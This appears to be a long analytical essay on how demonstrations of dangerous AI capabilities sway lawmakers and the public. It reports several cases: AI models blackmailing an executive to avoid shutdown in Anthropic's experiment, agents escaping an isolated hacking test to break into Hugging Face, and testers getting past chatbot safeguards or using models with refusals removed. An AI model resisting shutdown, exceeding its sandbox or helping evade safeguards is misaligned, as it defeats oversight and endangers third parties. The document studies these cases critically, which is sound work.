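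Fact-checks seem to be the only remedy anyone has tested directly against a false denial. In their May 2021 experiment, Schiff and colleagues showed some people the appeal to uncertainty followed by a statement that rejected it. Support for the politician was then about the same as if the politician had said nothing. Williamson concludes in a summary that fact-checks effectively eliminate the dividend, but the fact-check in this experiment had little to remove, because the denial alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from chance.

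In principle, a reliable check could greatly change how much viewers should trust a clip that someone has denied. The viewers in the worked example think that 30 per cent of clips are fake. Suppose a checker correctly passes 90 per cent of genuine clips and wrongly passes 10 per cent of fakes. Of the 440 clips that people deny, 126 genuine ones and 30 fakes would pass, so a viewer who hears that a denied clip has passed should put the chance that it is genuine at 81 per cent instead of 32.

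It is hard to find a checker that is both reliable and trusted. Detection software often does well in the laboratory but much worse on compressed or reposted files. Human fact-checkers in Sudan told Mohamed that their reports reach far fewer people than the original claims, and that users who dislike a verdict accuse them of bias.

Examining the original device may give a firmer answer. In an article included in the committee's papers, digital forensics expert Lars Daniel recommends looking at the phone or camera, not just the file. A genuine photograph is normally stored among thousands of others with consistent dates, locations and file names, while a fabricated message may have no matching entry in the phone's records. This works well in a lawsuit, where a court can order someone to hand over a phone. It is less useful to a voter, or in a case like the one in Iowa, where the police could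 not find the device.

Provenance records could let a publisher answer a denial without handing over the device. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined efforts to build such records into cameras, but Daniel notes that most photographs submitted as evidence still have none. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen, the camera will also record it as a new and genuine photograph. The recordings that politicians most want to deny are often secret, and leakers may remove any record that could identify them.

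Journalists could also borrow the courts' approach by asking a politician who calls a recording a deepfake what is wrong with it. An innocent person may be able to show that they were somewhere else or produce the unaltered footage. A politician who says only that anything can be faked has given no reason to doubt this recording, and reporters can say so in the same sentence as the denial.

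## Demonstrations of dangerous abilities for lawmakers

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, once took a small black box into the White House grounds when he went to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

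People who demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities to lawmakers aim to prompt action as well as change beliefs. A lawmaker who becomes worried about AI can call a hearing, question a company or write a bill.

### How a briefing works

Advocacy groups, government researchers and AI companies hold these demonstrations, usually in a congressional building and often in private. Members of Congress attend some of them, but much of the audience is staff, who prepare members for hearings and help draft bills. The presenter gives an AI system a harmful request, and the audience watches the response. In some sessions, audience members also type requests.

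Presenters normally withhold details that would help someone repeat the demonstration, such as the names of the models or their exact output. Outsiders therefore learn about these demonstrations mainly from what attendees tell reporters.

Some presenters hope their demonstrations will lead to new laws, while CivAI's founders say they leave policy to the politicians. Siddharth Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that he hoped lawmakers' decisions would reflect the present state of the technology "rather than some outdated impression of it".

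### An exhibition and a private app

On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, brought research teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building. Its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) describes visitors trying tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented where drones were deployed. Many congressional staffers came, as did Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and trained physicist who probably needed the introduction less than most members.

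The exhibits covered very different kinds of risk, from fraud that criminals might soon attempt to the much more speculative danger of human extinction. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, showed a system that could phone businesses and government offices and converse in a synthetic voice. At another exhibit, Westover and Blair's *AI Strategic Deception* presented AI's capacity to deceive as one reason to worry about extinction.

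Two days after the event, the organisers wrote that they were confident the exhibition would "help motivate Congress to pass legislation". It was too early to know whether it had.

In May 2025, CivAI gave legislative staff in Sacramento a demonstration that included fake news stories about polling stations closing because of threats. It has also testified before a committee of the Texas House and briefed staff at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some officials have shown the material to others, including Michael Moore, the Arizona security chief, who has presented it to election officials from all 15 of the state's counties and to three or four other secretary of state offices.

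The demonstration that attracted the most attention is a private one by CivAI. In January 2026 TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* described an app that got popular AI models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Users could click on any step to have it explained. CivAI had shown the app about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. Lucas Hansen told States Newsroom that CivAI keeps the demonstration private so as not to inspire anyone. CivAI's many public demonstrations include one in which AI models resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

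The TIME reporter, who was not a biologist, could not tell whether the instructions would work. Hiregowdara said independent biologists and virologists had checked them and found them "by and large correct". Google replied that it could not verify the research because it had not been able to review it. Anthropic had previously assessed how much its model could help a novice and placed it below the company's threshold for danger. These statements don't quite contradict each other, because instructions can be mostly correct and still be of little use to a novice.

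Hiregowdara also described a meeting with senior staff in a congressional office that worked on national security. An AI company's lobbyists had visited two weeks earlier and said that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour. The staff were "shocked" to see the app get past the guardrails.

The staff's trust in the lobbyists presumably fell, probably with some justification. But the app that TIME saw used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older models that were easier to manipulate than Google's and Anthropic's latest ones. If the lobbyists were talking about newer models, they may have been closer to the truth than the demonstration suggested. Staff would need to know which models each side meant before deciding how far to trust either. The only account of the meeting comes from CivAI.

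### Models without safeguards

On 22 April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security invited all members of the House to a closed session. Presenters from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that works with the Department of Homeland Security, described an experiment in which researchers asked two models for a plan to attack a public celebration in Washington. The "censored" model, a category that includes ChatGPT and Claude, refused, but the "abliterated" model, whose refusal mechanism someone had disabled, gave step-by-step instructions.

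Members then asked models of the second kind their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Members could easily mistake a fast, fluent answer for a correct one, and they could hardly check it during the session.

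The lawmakers left sounding alarmed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) quotes August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, calling what he had seen "very scary" and saying that "guardrails need to be attached". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, found it "rather frightening" and said Congress was "light years behind".

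Pfluger's conclusion does not quite follow from the experiment. The censored model's guardrails worked. The trouble came from a model whose guardrails someone had removed, which is possible when people can download and alter a model. A law requiring companies to add guardrails would do little about that unless it also dealt with their removal. Ogles came closer to the problem when he said that most of the tools were "readily off the shelf".

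### A company shows its own model

Three weeks later, on 13 May, Anthropic gave members of the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos. The company had withheld this model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that members watched the model identify vulnerabilities and reason about them.

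Garbarino described a Mythos demonstration, possibly the same one, in late June. According to The News International's *It's scary* (2026), Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system, presumably a test version, and withdraw money from accounts. Mythos did so, then repaired the flaw.

Both demonstrations were alarming, but the April one led to calls for guardrails and the May one to calls for wider government use of AI. A committee aide said the May session had "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models so that they could repair vulnerabilities before enemies exploited them. Members also discussed how to stay ahead of China and prevent it from getting advanced chips.

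The difference is partly reasonable, because a tool that finds flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. But the presenter may also have mattered. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk", and members asked whether this was affecting the government's use of its models. The company stood to gain if Congress believed agencies needed Mythos. In Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, a critic accuses Anthropic of advertising its own trustworthiness by building "a very scary thing" and then holding it back. Anthropic replied that the delay gave defenders time, and that it and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Both could be right, since Anthropic's work could be useful even if the company also benefited from the fear it caused.

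### Government auditors try it themselves

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine how criminals and terrorists could misuse commercial AI. GAO audits the government for Congress and has no AI product to sell. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), describes how its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms, in spring 2026. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

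All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. In every test the investigators triggered the platform's safeguards, which refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but they got around them with common techniques. GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but combining it into a plan might have taken weeks or months without the platforms.

GAO checked the plans much more thoroughly than anyone could at a briefing. Its investigators visited sites and consulted experts, including a fire department's bomb squad commander. They concluded that the plans were viable but found mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets.

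GAO redacted the details and identified the platforms only by letter. It also ran each test only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so the results don't show how often such attempts succeed or which company's safeguards are weakest.

Anthropic replied that it could not verify GAO's findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.

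### What happened afterwards

Lawmakers' statements after these demonstrations are easier to find than evidence of what they did because of them. The table lists later steps that reporters documented, including a bill described in Fortune (2026) and plans for a hearing reported in CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*.

| Demonstration | Later steps | Reasons to doubt that the demonstration caused them |
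|---|---|---|
| CivAI's biology app, shown by late 2025 | In February 2026 two senators introduced a bill to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and customers. | CivAI's founders say they don't pitch specific policies, and the bill had support from AI companies and the sellers themselves. |
| Models without safeguards, April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed committee staff the next day. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill for a federal AI framework the following week. | Anthropic called its briefing part of "ongoing engagement". A federal framework takes longer than a week to write. |
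| Mythos, May 2026 | Ogles planned a hearing, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing. In June Garbarino backed an AI framework from Obernolte and Lori Trahan. | Ogles had missed the demonstration. Garbarino was already discussing AI policy with Obernolte in April. |
| GAO's tests, published November 2026 | Hassan promised a hearing early in 2027. The companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. | Hassan had requested the tests. AI companies update their models and safeguards all the time. |

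The demonstrations may nonetheless have made a bill more urgent or won it another supporter, and such effects rarely leave a public record. Ogles, for example, missed the Mythos session but had attended the one in April. Still, the documented steps are mostly plans, requests and bills that were probably under way already.

Another problem is that members choose whether to attend. Those who already worry about AI, or sit on a committee that deals with it, are more likely to come and more likely to act later, whatever they see. Hassan is the extreme case, since she was concerned enough to commission the investigation.

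The quotations are also selective. The April session was bipartisan, but all four members quoted in the two main reports were Republicans. Members who found the demonstration unconvincing had little reason to tell reporters so.

Other alarming news makes the effects even harder to separate. Five days before the April session, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the White House was arranging talks about Mythos. In the week of the session, Florida widened an investigation of OpenAI after a university shooting. When GAO's findings came out in November, people already knew of gunmen in Florida and Canada who had used AI to plan attacks. Anthropic had also disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. A member who became more worried in any of these periods could have been reacting to the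 news, the demonstrations or both.

Real events also seem to have prompted firmer action than demonstrations did. On 12 June the White House imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models. It did so after suspicions arose that a group linked to China had gained access to one of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that within a week a bipartisan group of House members had written to the administration to ask why. Later in the year lawmakers sent Anthropic questions about security incidents involving its models and were dissatisfied with the reply. In a follow-up letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they pressed for more material, asked the company to set a date for supplying it, and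 called its unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning".

Letters are a modest form of action too, but these asked one organisation to account for one event. A demonstration gives lawmakers less to pursue because nobody has done anything wrong yet. Garbarino described the difficulty after seeing Mythos: "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is."

The published accounts of these sessions don't measure what members believed beforehand or compare them with members who stayed away. An organiser could easily collect both kinds of data. CivAI, for instance, could recruit 40 interested offices and randomly choose 20 to see the demonstration first. Before the other 20 saw it, researchers would ask staff in all 40 how likely they thought various kinds of attack were and which safeguards they believed would work. They could also record which offices went on to support a bill or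 question a company. With so few offices, only a large effect would be detectable, but both groups would have been interested enough to sign up, which would remove the main flaw in the existing evidence.

### Why lawmakers are a special audience

A committee chair who overestimates a danger can devote months of hearings to it or write the mistake into law, whereas a television viewer who does so mostly makes private mistakes, such as doubting a genuine video. Dismissing a real danger is just as serious, because the chair may leave everyone exposed to it. One vivid case can be enough to prompt hearings or legislation, since a single member can introduce a bill without first convincing anyone else.

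Lawmakers also have very little time to check what they see. GAO's investigation ran from December 2025 to October 2026, while a member may see a demonstration between two votes and rely on staff for the rest. Few members have the background to assess a demonstration themselves. Garbarino guessed that "95% of my colleagues" did not understand what was happening in AI, which suggests that many have to judge the presenter instead of the evidence.

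Calibrated trust therefore requires a lawmaker, unlike someone judging a video, to know roughly how likely each danger is, because time spent on one is not available for another. A demonstration is little help with this, because it would look the same however many people attempted an attack. Suppose that AI raises a would-be attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. If 20 people a year try, that means one additional successful attack every five years. If one person tries every ten years, it means one every thousand years.

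A lawmaker could reasonably spend more time on pathogens than on voice cloning, even if voice fraud is thousands of times more common, because a pandemic might kill millions of people, whereas voice fraud usually costs its victims money. But that judgement depends on estimates of how many people would attempt each, how much AI would help them and how much harm they would do. Organisers could present those estimates, with their uncertainty, alongside the demonstration. They could also ask lawmakers to rank the dangers before and after the briefing, to see whether it had improved their sense of proportion or only frightened them.

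## What a staged demonstration proves about danger

A single demonstration in which an AI model produces an attack plan is enough to show a lawmaker that the model can produce one. It does not show how often the model would do so, how much help it needed, or what the plan adds to what a person could work out without AI.

One successful demonstration proves that a behavior is possible. If a company claims that its safeguards always stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, a single explanation refutes the claim, however hard the demonstrator had to work for it. But one success is very weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail, because a demonstrator can keep trying until something works and then show only that attempt.

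### From one success to a rate

Suppose a viewer thinks a model is equally likely to be bad, misbehaving in nine runs out of ten, or fairly safe, misbehaving in one run out of 1,000. If a demonstrator runs the model 3,000 times, an example of misbehaviour is practically certain if the model is bad and 95 per cent likely if it is fairly safe. A viewer who knows how many runs there were and sees one example should raise the probability that the model is bad from 50 per cent to only 51.

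If the demonstrator instead announces a single attempt and makes it in front of the audience, a success is 900 times as likely with the bad model, so a viewer who sees one can be almost certain that the model is the bad one. But this works only if the demonstrator hasn't rehearsed. A request already known to work shows how the model responds to that request, but is little evidence of how it responds to others.

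Viewers could judge the danger far better if they knew how many attempts the demonstrator made, how many failed, what people did to help the system, and what happens without AI. The comparison without AI is easy to forget. If 30 out of 100 novices could complete a dangerous task with a chatbot and 28 out of 100 could with a search engine, the chatbot would add very little, but a film of any of the 30 would look alarming. When the worry is about how an AI system itself behaves, the equivalent comparison is with how the same system behaves in an ordinary situation.

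Some famous demonstrations were published with few details of how they were run. In 2023, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 described how the model posed as a blind person to try to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, to solve a test that keeps bots out. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

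### The blackmail experiment

A better-documented example is the experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Researchers gave AI models the role of "Alex", an assistant that could read all of a fictional company's emails and send its own. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers then counted how often the model tried to stop the shutdown by threatening to expose the affair.

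The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, running each 100 times. In one version, the model faced replacement and also had an assigned goal, serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. In another, it faced replacement but had no such goal. In a control version, it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. The table shows the share of runs with blackmail for six of the models.

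| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |

The researchers report attempts, failures and a comparison, and describe their own considerable role in producing the misbehaviour. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of the Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic accepts that putting so many important facts side by side may have nudged the models towards using all of them.

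The 96 per cent is therefore the chance of blackmail in a situation that people built to produce it. To estimate the danger in real use, one would have to multiply it by the chance of such a situation arising, which nobody has measured. In 100 million sessions, there would be about 96 attempts at blackmail if one session in a million resembled the experiment, but probably none if only one in a billion did.

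When it published the results, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. In a separate assessment, it judged the risk of serious sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be low and was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. This assessment is compatible with the 96 per cent figure, though a reader who knows only that figure may find it hard to believe.

News reports had to condense these details. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), published a month before the full results, said that the company and the emails were fictional. But its opening sentence said the model had "resorted to blackmail when told it would be taken offline", which makes the threat of shutdown sound like enough to cause blackmail, although it was not enough for several models in the later test.

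In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If the model misbehaved only because it had recognised a test, one would expect the opposite. This evidence isn't decisive, because the researchers could not randomly assign what the model concluded, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

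### The dispute over contrived cases

People who stage such cases often believe that abstract argument has failed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public. They think this is partly because people have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team gave the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus a similar reason for the blackmail exercise, saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

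That is one person's account of the motive. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, has given a more scientific one, saying the team was looking for situations in which safety training fails. Both accounts can be true, but a case someone chose because it is memorable is unlikely to be typical.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute made the best-known scientific criticism. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such stories convinced many people that apes could form sentences. But the researchers had not recorded how often apes produced meaningless combinations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace did so with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had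 been unknowingly prompting the signs, and funding for the field then collapsed.

The paper argues that research on scheming likewise relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes results in language that implies intention. It attributes much of the alarm to the story built around each test. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between the two without alarming anyone. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down faces the same kind of conflict, but if it wavers, people describe it as resisting shutdown.

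Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they do not claim that it is impossible or even unlikely. The blackmail experiment had a control condition and reported rates, so their complaint about missing controls does not apply to it. They also object to contrived scenarios, and Anthropic largely concedes that this objection applies to the experiment.

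The value of contrived cases is still in dispute. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests as evidence that a behaviour exists, not that it is common. Hubinger makes the same defence and adds that the company had trained its models not to blackmail anyone, even in far-fetched situations, so each instance of blackmail exposes a failure of that training. He describes the work as an early step towards finding the most realistic situations in which models misbehave. This is a good argument for doing the experiment, but a weaker one for showing the result to people who will take it as a forecast.

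The blogger Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, reports a much harsher verdict from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to make the characters more professional and the replacement more like an ordinary change of supplier. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in one of 30 runs, but it accepted the change without trying to undermine it in only about half. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result.

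The prompt still contained an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist changed that instruction, the results were very different. An audience watching the model plot against its replacement would want to know that its behavior depended so much on one line, and whether a real employer might write that line. A few dozen runs by one person are weak evidence, but they show how demonstrators could remove the prompts one at a time and report the results, so that the audience can see how much human help the model had.

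### Explaining a demonstration away

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who regards extinction as a serious risk, doubts that demonstrations will change the minds of the optimists they are meant to persuade. Someone who understands AI can examine the code, the training and the prompt, and conclude that the system was obviously going to do what it did. Because the result doesn't surprise them, optimists see no reason to worry more. Even people who could not have predicted the result may feel afterwards that they could have.

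Byrnes suggests telling such people that the demonstration is meant for someone else. Their optimism may rest on beliefs about how people and institutions will behave, and no demonstration of software can test those.

In the discussion, one commenter replied that the demonstrations were too weak. A person who cannot believe that a small piece of metal could hurt anyone at a distance will believe it after watching someone shoot an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that this would work on some people, but said that only an actual disaster could disprove the belief that no government would ever allow a deadly AI system to run. The commenter then suggested that it would be more practical to ask how many important decision-makers a given demonstration would influence, and at what cost.

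Another commenter sorted sceptics by what they doubt. Demonstrations of ability can persuade people who think powerful AI is centuries away, and demonstrations of bad behaviour can persuade some who expect intelligent machines to be kind. A third group thinks humans would always stay in control, and nobody can safely stage an AI takeover to persuade them otherwise.

A sceptic in the same discussion accepted Byrnes's description of the optimist as a fair caricature, but named results that would change their mind, such as a system trained only to predict text starting to pursue goals single-mindedly. More examples of an AI system pursuing a goal that someone had given it would not persuade them. Another participant worried that a society that rewards people for raising alarms without evidence will get many false alarms.

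The optimists' reaction can be rational, although Byrnes treats it mainly as an obstacle. People who correctly predicted a result have no reason to change their minds when they see it. But they are hard to tell apart from people who only think they would have predicted it. Demonstrators could distinguish the two groups by asking the audience to write down predictions beforehand, including how many runs out of 100 will go wrong, so that anyone who wrote "none" could not later call the result obvious.

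### What makes people more worried

Several studies have measured how stories, articles and talks affect concern about AI. Most involved no live demonstration, but they show how easily people's level of concern changes.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics. Concern rose after every kind of story, but stories about one person raised it by only 0.06 points more on the study's scale (p = .016).

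According to the text of the write-up, readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, but according to the chart's caption, they found them less vivid. The caption is probably wrong, because vividness accounts for most of the extra concern in the statistical analysis, which makes sense only if the stories about individuals were more vivid. But the researchers randomly assigned the stories, not their vividness, so something else about the stories may have mattered.

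The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was hypothetical and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the 97 readers included in the analysis viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Results for fear of losing control of AI were inconclusive, even though such articles usually stress that danger. Views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed.

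The evidence for the first change is very strong. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if views had shifted as if they had not. For the apparent loss of confidence in safety testing, the ratio was only 37. Some of that loss may also come from differences between the questions, because the researchers asked different ones about testing before and after the packet, in the same order for everyone.

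The nearest thing to a public demonstration was an evening event at Harvard University in March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after it. Soares, who had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. He and Kestin then talked for about 35 minutes, with Kestin raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

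Participants chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but the estimated mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it. Ten people are too few to show a trend, but this is roughly what Byrnes would predict. Similarly, the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts who read articles about safety became only slightly more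 concerned, by an amount that could be due to chance.

The Harvard event had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares also co-wrote the paper and is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about extinction from AI.

Making a danger feel close does not always change opinions about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to imagine how a distant risk would affect their own lives. Those who pictured a day without satellites, for example, noticed that payments and navigation depended on them. Both risks in the study came to feel closer, but people's attitudes changed less reliably. Specific details made the scenarios more vivid but also gave people more to dispute, which is a problem for demonstrators who rely heavily on personal details.

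Frightening people about one danger need not distract them from others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports this finding from three experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines.

### More concern or more accurate concern?

None of these studies measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate. They measured concern, confidence or probability estimates, and nobody knows the right answer to the biggest question they asked. At Harvard, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same result by making people surer of something false.

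If AI researchers' estimates were anywhere near right, the event moved the Harvard audience further from the truth. In a 2023 survey, the researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent, while the audience's median was already about 50 per cent before the talk. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Harvard question assumed that companies would face little outside interference and AI improved greatly between the two surveys. The researchers may also have been too optimistic.

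Campaigners do not always aim for accuracy. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and report that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and the risk of extinction the least. They recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how frequent something is by how easily an example comes to mind. This is sound advice for getting attention, but it exploits a known error of judgement.

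Researchers could measure the accuracy of people's beliefs by asking questions with known answers. After showing people the blackmail experiment, they could ask how often the same models blackmailed anyone in the control version, or how many real cases Anthropic had reported. Half the audience would see only the threatening email, and the other half would also see the table of rates. If the second group answered more accurately and was still concerned enough to want further testing, demonstrators would have little excuse for leaving the table out.

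### Who is giving the warning

Audiences also judge who is giving a warning. In September 2026 some Republican members of Congress dismissed AI companies' warnings about their own technology as a bid for money. They had a point, because a company may profit from the fear it causes, as with Anthropic and Mythos, and new rules may burden its smaller rivals. But companies can also profit from hiding dangers, so the profit motive alone doesn't show whether they are exaggerating or understating the danger.

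A demonstrator's interests influence which case they look for, how long they search and which result the audience sees, so viewers have good reason to discount any impression of how common the danger is. Those interests give viewers much less reason to doubt that the event happened, provided that outsiders can repeat it. Anthropic released the code for the blackmail experiment, which let people who distrusted the company run their own tests.

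Non-profit organisations and academics have interests as well, and sincere concern can bias researchers as much as money can. Summerfield and colleagues observe that most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

### A break-in that nobody staged

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

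The objection that the scenario was contrived is much weaker here than in the blackmail experiment, because nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking an outside company. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so an optimist could still argue that they had only hacked more than they should. The break-in also doesn't show how often agents would do this. The 700 agents were in contact with one another, so their behavior is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, and estimating a rate would require knowing how many similar tests passed without a break-in.

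The consequences were much more concrete than those of any staged case, including the blackmail experiment, which had produced headlines and material for other people's demonstrations. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that inadequate safeguards had made such an attack foreseeable. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

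Officials had a real event and a company to hold responsible, as they did in the security incidents that prompted letters from Congress. A staged demonstration can reveal a weakness before it hurts someone, but officials who wait until someone is hurt will respond only to real incidents.

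## What demonstrations teach attackers

A demonstration that alarms lawmakers can also teach attackers. Organisers usually leave out working details to guard against this. But attackers may also benefit from learning that something is possible, or that experts are frightened of it, and it is hard to hold a demonstration without revealing that.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a skilled person to work out the rest. For example, the "mere demonstration" that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already public. Attackers cannot investigate every way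 to do harm, but they can avoid a long search if they know which weaknesses worry defenders most.

Removing the details addresses only the data hazard. If a presenter blurs every line of a chatbot's attack plan, the audience still learns that a chatbot can write one and that officials take it seriously. Concealment can even draw more attention, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

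### The 1999 memo

The standard evidence that warnings can inspire attackers is a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, to the head of its military committee. An article by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center quotes the message, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that the weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

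Pita and Gunaratna suggest that this may refer to William Cohen, then the US secretary of defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. His staged demonstration gave no working details, and the prediction was probably a great exaggeration.

The message mentions claims that the weapons were easy to make, as well as how dangerous they were. People who demonstrate AI often stress that anyone could do the same because it makes the danger feel close, but this also encourages attackers.

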